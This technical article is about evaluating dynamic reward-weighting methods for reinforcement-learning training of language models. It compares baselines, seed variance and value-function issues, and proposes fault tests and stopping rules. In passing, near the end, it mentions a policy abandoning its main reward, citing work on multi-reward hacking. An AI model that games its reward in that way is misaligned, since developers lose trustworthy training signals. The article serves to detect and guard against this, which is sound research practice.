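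1. Log every component without its weight.
2. Measure the intended outcome with something outside the composite reward.
3. Compare the dynamic run with training on the main reward alone and with fixed weights tuned on the same budget, using several random seeds.

### Logging the raw components

Suppose a policy averages 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for brevity. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, its composite reward is 0.75. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the composite to 0.66, although the policy has not changed. Changing the weights can also hide an improvement. If correctness rises to 0.65 and brevity slips to 0.88 while the weights change, the composite falls from 0.75 to 0.70, but under the old weights it would have risen to 0.77.

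AdaReward's weights don't have to add up to a constant. All four could double during training, which would double the weighted sum of the same raw scores. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest composite score might just be choosing the one with the largest weights.

The log should contain each component's raw average, its standard deviation within groups and its current weight. Standardized scores can't replace the raw averages because they average zero in every group. The log should also include each component's correlation with the advantage, which shows whether the weight has the intended effect. To get a single progress curve, a developer can compute a second composite with fixed reference weights and use it only for the log.

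### Measuring the outcome independently

Scoring a policy on new test problems with its training rule shows whether it has learned something general, but can't expose a flaw in the rule. The length results in *DVAO* use the same 4,000-token limit as its training reward. Lu and colleagues likewise score clarity on test problems with the measure they used as a reward. A high clarity score confirms that the model learned to write the markers, but readers may not find its answers any clearer.

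Qian and colleagues report a more independent check on their judge model. They swap the two answers the judge compares and count a verdict as stable only if it is correct in both orders. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, accuracy is 74.45% and stable accuracy is 67.98%. On PPE, which contains multilingual human preferences, the figures are 45.61% and 35.45%. No training reward measured this sensitivity to order. However, the published comparison of fixed and adaptive weights covers only plain accuracy, so it doesn't show whether AdaReward made the judge more stable.

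Qian and colleagues exclude any output from which their program can't read a verdict, so a model isn't penalized for breaking the required format, even though format was one of the training rewards. On RM-Bench, stable accuracy is higher than plain accuracy (89.54% against 87.54%), which is impossible on a single set of answers, so the two figures must cover different outputs. A fair comparison counts unreadable outputs as failures or reports their number for every method.

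### Choosing the baselines

Training on the main reward alone shows how much the other components help or hurt. In *DVAO*, their effect varied by model and task. Adding the length reward with DVAO lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics accuracy by five points but raised Qwen3-4B's from 39.9% to 42.2%. On tool calling, training Qwen2.5-3B on accuracy alone raised its score only from 36.1% to 36.6%, while a plain sum that included the format reward raised it to 51.0%. The format reward therefore seems to have helped the model learn correct calls even without dynamic weighting.

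The fixed-weight baseline should get as much tuning as the dynamic method. AdaReward has sixteen constants for four components: four starting weights, four targets, four bounds, two scaling factors, a smoothing constant and an update interval. Four fixed weights have only three values to tune, because only their ratios matter. If a developer tried eight settings of the dynamic rule, the fixed weights should get eight trials as well. If the dynamic method makes each step slower, the tuning budget should be in processor hours instead of trials. Both methods should use validation data for tuning and separate test data for the final result.

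The more scores vary between training runs, the larger the difference between two methods must be to reach statistical significance. With three runs per method, a standard t-test at the 5% level requires the mean scores to differ by about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs. With five runs per method, about 1.5 standard deviations is enough. This standard deviation has to be estimated from separate training runs, because repeated evaluations of one trained model don't measure it.

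### Value functions under moving weights

PPO's value function, a second network alongside the policy, learns to predict the reward from past rewards. If the policy scores 0.6 and 0.9 on two reward components with equal weights, the network learns to predict 0.75. When the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2, the average reward drops immediately to 0.66, but the prediction stays near 0.75 until the network learns the new target. Until then, an average response gets an advantage of −0.09.

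If the error is the same for every response to a prompt, it averages out over many samples and only makes the updates noisier. But PPO can also use the network's predictions partway through a response to estimate the reward still to come. The errors then differ from token to token and can push the policy in the wrong direction.

Predicting each component separately avoids most of the problem. The program multiplies the predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 by the current weights and adds the results, which gives 0.66 immediately. The network still has to keep up with changes in the policy, but no longer with changes in the weights. PopArt, the rescaling algorithm described earlier, would not be enough, because it corrects for the size of a single target and can't separate the components inside it.

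Stored rewards go out of date in the same way. Kurin and colleagues, working with simulated robots, found that an earlier program normalized each reward with a moving average before storing it, so two similar experiences could be stored with very different rewards. They instead stored raw rewards and normalized them only when drawing a training batch. With a composite reward, the equivalent is to store the component scores and apply the current weights when each batch is drawn.

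GRPO does not carry over a baseline from earlier weights. The program scores the whole group with the same weights, so the group average changes as soon as the weights do.

### How a policy moves its own weights

SAW, DVAO and AdaReward all compute weights from statistics of the policy's own responses. Each update treats the weights as constants, so it doesn't reward a response for shifting them. The responses still indirectly affect what the policy learns next, because their statistics determine the weights.

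This loop can correct a decline or reinforce it. Suppose the share of safe responses falls from 50% to 5% while the share of correct ones stays at 50%. DVAO lowers the weight on safety from 50% to 30%, because the safety scores now vary less. SAW raises it to 81%, because safe responses have become rare. If no response is safe, both rules give safety no weight. A component that the policy always fails therefore stops affecting its training, even if the policy did nothing to plan this.

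Because the weights react to the policy, two runs of the same method produce different sequences of weights and therefore different rewards. Replaying one run's weights would separate the value of the sequence from the value of reacting to the policy. The developer records the weights from one dynamic run and trains a second policy, with another seed, on the recorded sequence. If the second policy does equally well, a preset schedule would have been enough. A third run, with the weights fixed at their recorded averages, tests whether they needed to change during training. *GradNorm*'s comparison with derived fixed weights, described earlier, was a test of this kind.

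### Fixed sums in multi-task learning

Multi-task learning had a similar dispute over optimizers that rebalance or edit the gradients of different tasks. In the 2022 retest mentioned earlier, Kurin and colleagues compared several of these optimizers with the simplest baseline, which adds the task losses with every weight set to one.

Kurin and colleagues compared specialized optimizers with a plain sum of the task losses on three image datasets and Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. On the images, they tuned standard regularization for every method. On Meta-World, they enlarged the replay buffer, regularized the policy and changed the reward normalization. No specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum on the images, and none significantly beat it on sets of 10 or 50 robot tasks. Yu and colleagues had reported large gains for PCGrad, one of the specialized optimizers,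 but Kurin and colleagues believe their baseline was weak because they did not normalize the rewards.

On 50 tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and two other optimizers needed more than a week, enough time for eleven plain runs. A fourth optimizer, IMTL, crashed in every robot run because its numbers overflowed, possibly because nothing limited its scaling factors. Dynamic reward weights without bounds could fail in the same way.

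Two of the competing methods drew their task weights at random at every step. On Multi-MNIST, a set of overlapping handwritten digits, no method clearly beat these two or any other. Kurin and colleagues also examined GradDrop, which randomly removes parts of the gradients based on whether their signs conflict. A version that ignored the signs closely matched it on CelebA, a set of face photographs. Changing weights can therefore help, or at least do no harm, for reasons unrelated to the quantity meant to guide them. Random weights would also be a useful control for a dynamic reward.

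*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* reached a similar conclusion from large experiments on language and vision. The specialized optimizers did no better than ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses could. Its baseline differs from that of Kurin and colleagues, who left all the weights at one and relied on regularization.

These results don't necessarily apply to composite rewards, because the optimizers mostly worked on gradients from separate tasks, whereas the components of a composite reward score the same response. But they show that an untuned baseline can easily make a new method look better than it is.

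### A sweep of fixed weights in reinforcement learning

The closest equivalent for composite rewards comes from *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), in which Li, Guo and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and to find when an event occurs. The reward had components for format, task success and response length.

Their method, Group-Relative Advantage Balancing or GRAB, computes new weights for every group. It looks for the weights that make the weighted sum of the standardized components vary as little as possible, then applies them to the raw scores and standardizes the result. For two components with correlation ρ and weights of α and 1 − α, the variance is

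α² + (1 − α)² + 2α(1 − α)ρ

This is lowest at α = 0.5 for any ρ below 1, so GRAB is identical to GRPO with equal weights in groups where only two components vary. With three components, GRAB gives more weight to those that are negatively correlated with each other. For example, if task success and length have a correlation of −0.5 and format is uncorrelated with both, the weights are 0.4 for task success, 0.4 for length and 0.2 for format.

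Li and colleagues compared GRAB with four sets of fixed weights on Charades-TimeLens, a test of finding events in short videos. Accuracy is the percentage of predicted time spans whose overlap with the true span is at least half of the total time the two cover.

| Weights on format, task and length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1 | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9 | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6 | 846 |
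| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8 | 468 |
| GRAB | 43.4 | 579 |

The second row shows the best fixed setting they found. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.30 points for this setting and 0.25 for GRAB. By the t-test above, a gap would have to exceed about 0.6 points to be significant, so the lead of 0.5 is not established. The difference in length is certainly real, at 352 tokens against standard deviations of 14 and 9. On three further benchmarks, GRAB's responses were 13 to 39% shorter than those from the best fixed weights, and accuracy again differed by less than a point in either direction.

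GRAB's responses ended up between 468 and 846 tokens long, a range that none of the fixed settings produced. Weights of 1, 2 and 2 would probably have produced responses in that range. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring settings (1, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4) gives an accuracy of only 39.0% at 579 tokens, so the missing setting would have to do much better than this estimate to match GRAB. Li and colleagues describe the four settings as varying one ratio, but the third also doubles the weight of format relative to the task.

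The most informative control would be a run with the weights held constant at GRAB's own averages, which were 0.15 for format, 0.39 for the task and 0.46 for length in groups where all three components varied. This would show whether GRAB gains from adapting to each group or from finding a good overall balance with little weight on format.

Li and colleagues also tested a single adaptive length weight, updated like a Lagrange multiplier. They chose its length target so that the responses were about as long as GRAB's, which makes accuracy directly comparable. GRAB scored 0.8 to 3.2 points higher on all nine accuracy measures. This supports weighting each group separately, although the baseline kept the format and task weights that had worked best with longer responses.

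### How the main papers tested their methods

The table compares the tests in five papers on dynamic weights.

| Paper | Model size | Repeated runs | Fixed baseline | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (SAW) | 1.5B and 3B | Four evaluations per tool-calling score | Equal weights | Public benchmark for tool calling, training judge for summaries |
| *DVAO* | 3B to 8B | 16 answers per mathematics problem, no repeated training reported | Equal weights, plus a sweep of five settings | Public benchmarks for accuracy, training rules for length and format |
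| Qian and colleagues (AdaReward) | 14B | None reported | One setting, values not given | Public benchmarks for judges |
| Lu and colleagues | 7B and 8B | Three for REINFORCE, fastest to converge reported | Three preset settings | Test problems, scored on the three training objectives |
| Li and colleagues (GRAB) | 4B, smaller test at 8B | Three seeds | Tuned by hand, plus a sweep of four settings | Public video benchmarks |

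Only Li and colleagues both compare against tuned fixed weights and report how much results vary across training seeds. *DVAO* has a wider sweep and tests DVAO and its competitors at the same five settings, but doesn't report variation across seeds. All five papers test methods they propose themselves, while the 2022 studies re-examined other people's methods.

### Three proposed fault tests

A normal run may never expose a weakness in the weighting rule, so a developer can introduce faults on purpose. The three tests below are proposals, not established practice. Each needs a comparison run with the same seed and prompts but without the faulty component.

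Another test replaces one component with noise by shuffling its scores among the responses in each group. This preserves the scores' average and spread but removes any link between a score and its response. The weight on this component should stay level or fall, and the main component should improve almost as fast as in the matching run.

Judging by their formulas, several rules would fail this test. Suppose the shuffled component stays at 50% while correctness rises from 50% to 95%. DVAO would raise the noise's weight from 50% to 70%, and SAW to 81%. With a target of 0.85, AdaReward would raise it from 2 to almost its upper bound of 4 within 35 steps. *DVAO* acknowledges that its rule may favour a noisy component. The test would measure how much that harms the trained policy. The sign of failure is a weight that keeps rising while the component's unshuffled score stays flat.

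In the **frozen-component test**, the program gives every response the same score on one component, as a broken grader might. That component should then contribute nothing to any advantage, so the advantages in the first batch should match those from the remaining components alone, apart from rounding. Adding random differences of 0.001 to the frozen score makes the test harder, because decoupled normalization can scale them up to the size of real score differences. GRAB drops components whose spread is below a threshold to prevent this.

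Restoring the grader after an outage tests whether the weight recovers. If a grader failure held AdaReward's main component at zero for 15 steps, the component's weight would climb from 5 to 9.7 with no visible effect, because identical scores cancel out. The increased weight would take full effect as soon as the grader worked again, and it would fall only after the score had passed its target. The logged weight should therefore stay constant during an outage or return quickly to its earlier value afterwards.

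One test is to add an easy, irrelevant component to the reward, such as one point for beginning with the word "Answer". Any response can meet this requirement without changing anything else, so a good recalibration rule should lose no accuracy. The earlier experiments with rewards for brevity and negative answers don't isolate the rule's effect as cleanly, because those rewards conflict with correctness on many problems.

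The new component should reach its maximum early and then lose influence. If 2% of responses satisfy it at first and 20% are correct, SAW would initially give it 78% of the weight. Once 98% satisfy it, its weight would drop to 7% if correctness were still at 20%. If correctness then remains below that of the matching run, the easy component has changed what the policy learned, even if its weight is now small.

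### When to stop a run

A falling composite is no reason to stop, because the weights alone can cause it. The developer should set the stopping rules in advance and base them on raw scores:

- Stop the frozen-component test at the first batch if the advantages don't match.
- Stop any run in which a weight overflows, or stays at its bound for ten updates while the component's raw score does not improve.
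- Stop when the main component's score on held-out data is more than two run-to-run standard deviations below the matching run in two consecutive checks.

Ten updates and two standard deviations are starting points that a developer should adjust to the task. The checks have to be frequent because the collapse that Joarder and colleagues observed took no more than 20 steps, so a check every 50 steps could have missed the whole decline. A policy may also pass the early checks and abandon the main reward later, as in the calculation from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, so a fault test should last at least until the main component has levelled off in the matching run.
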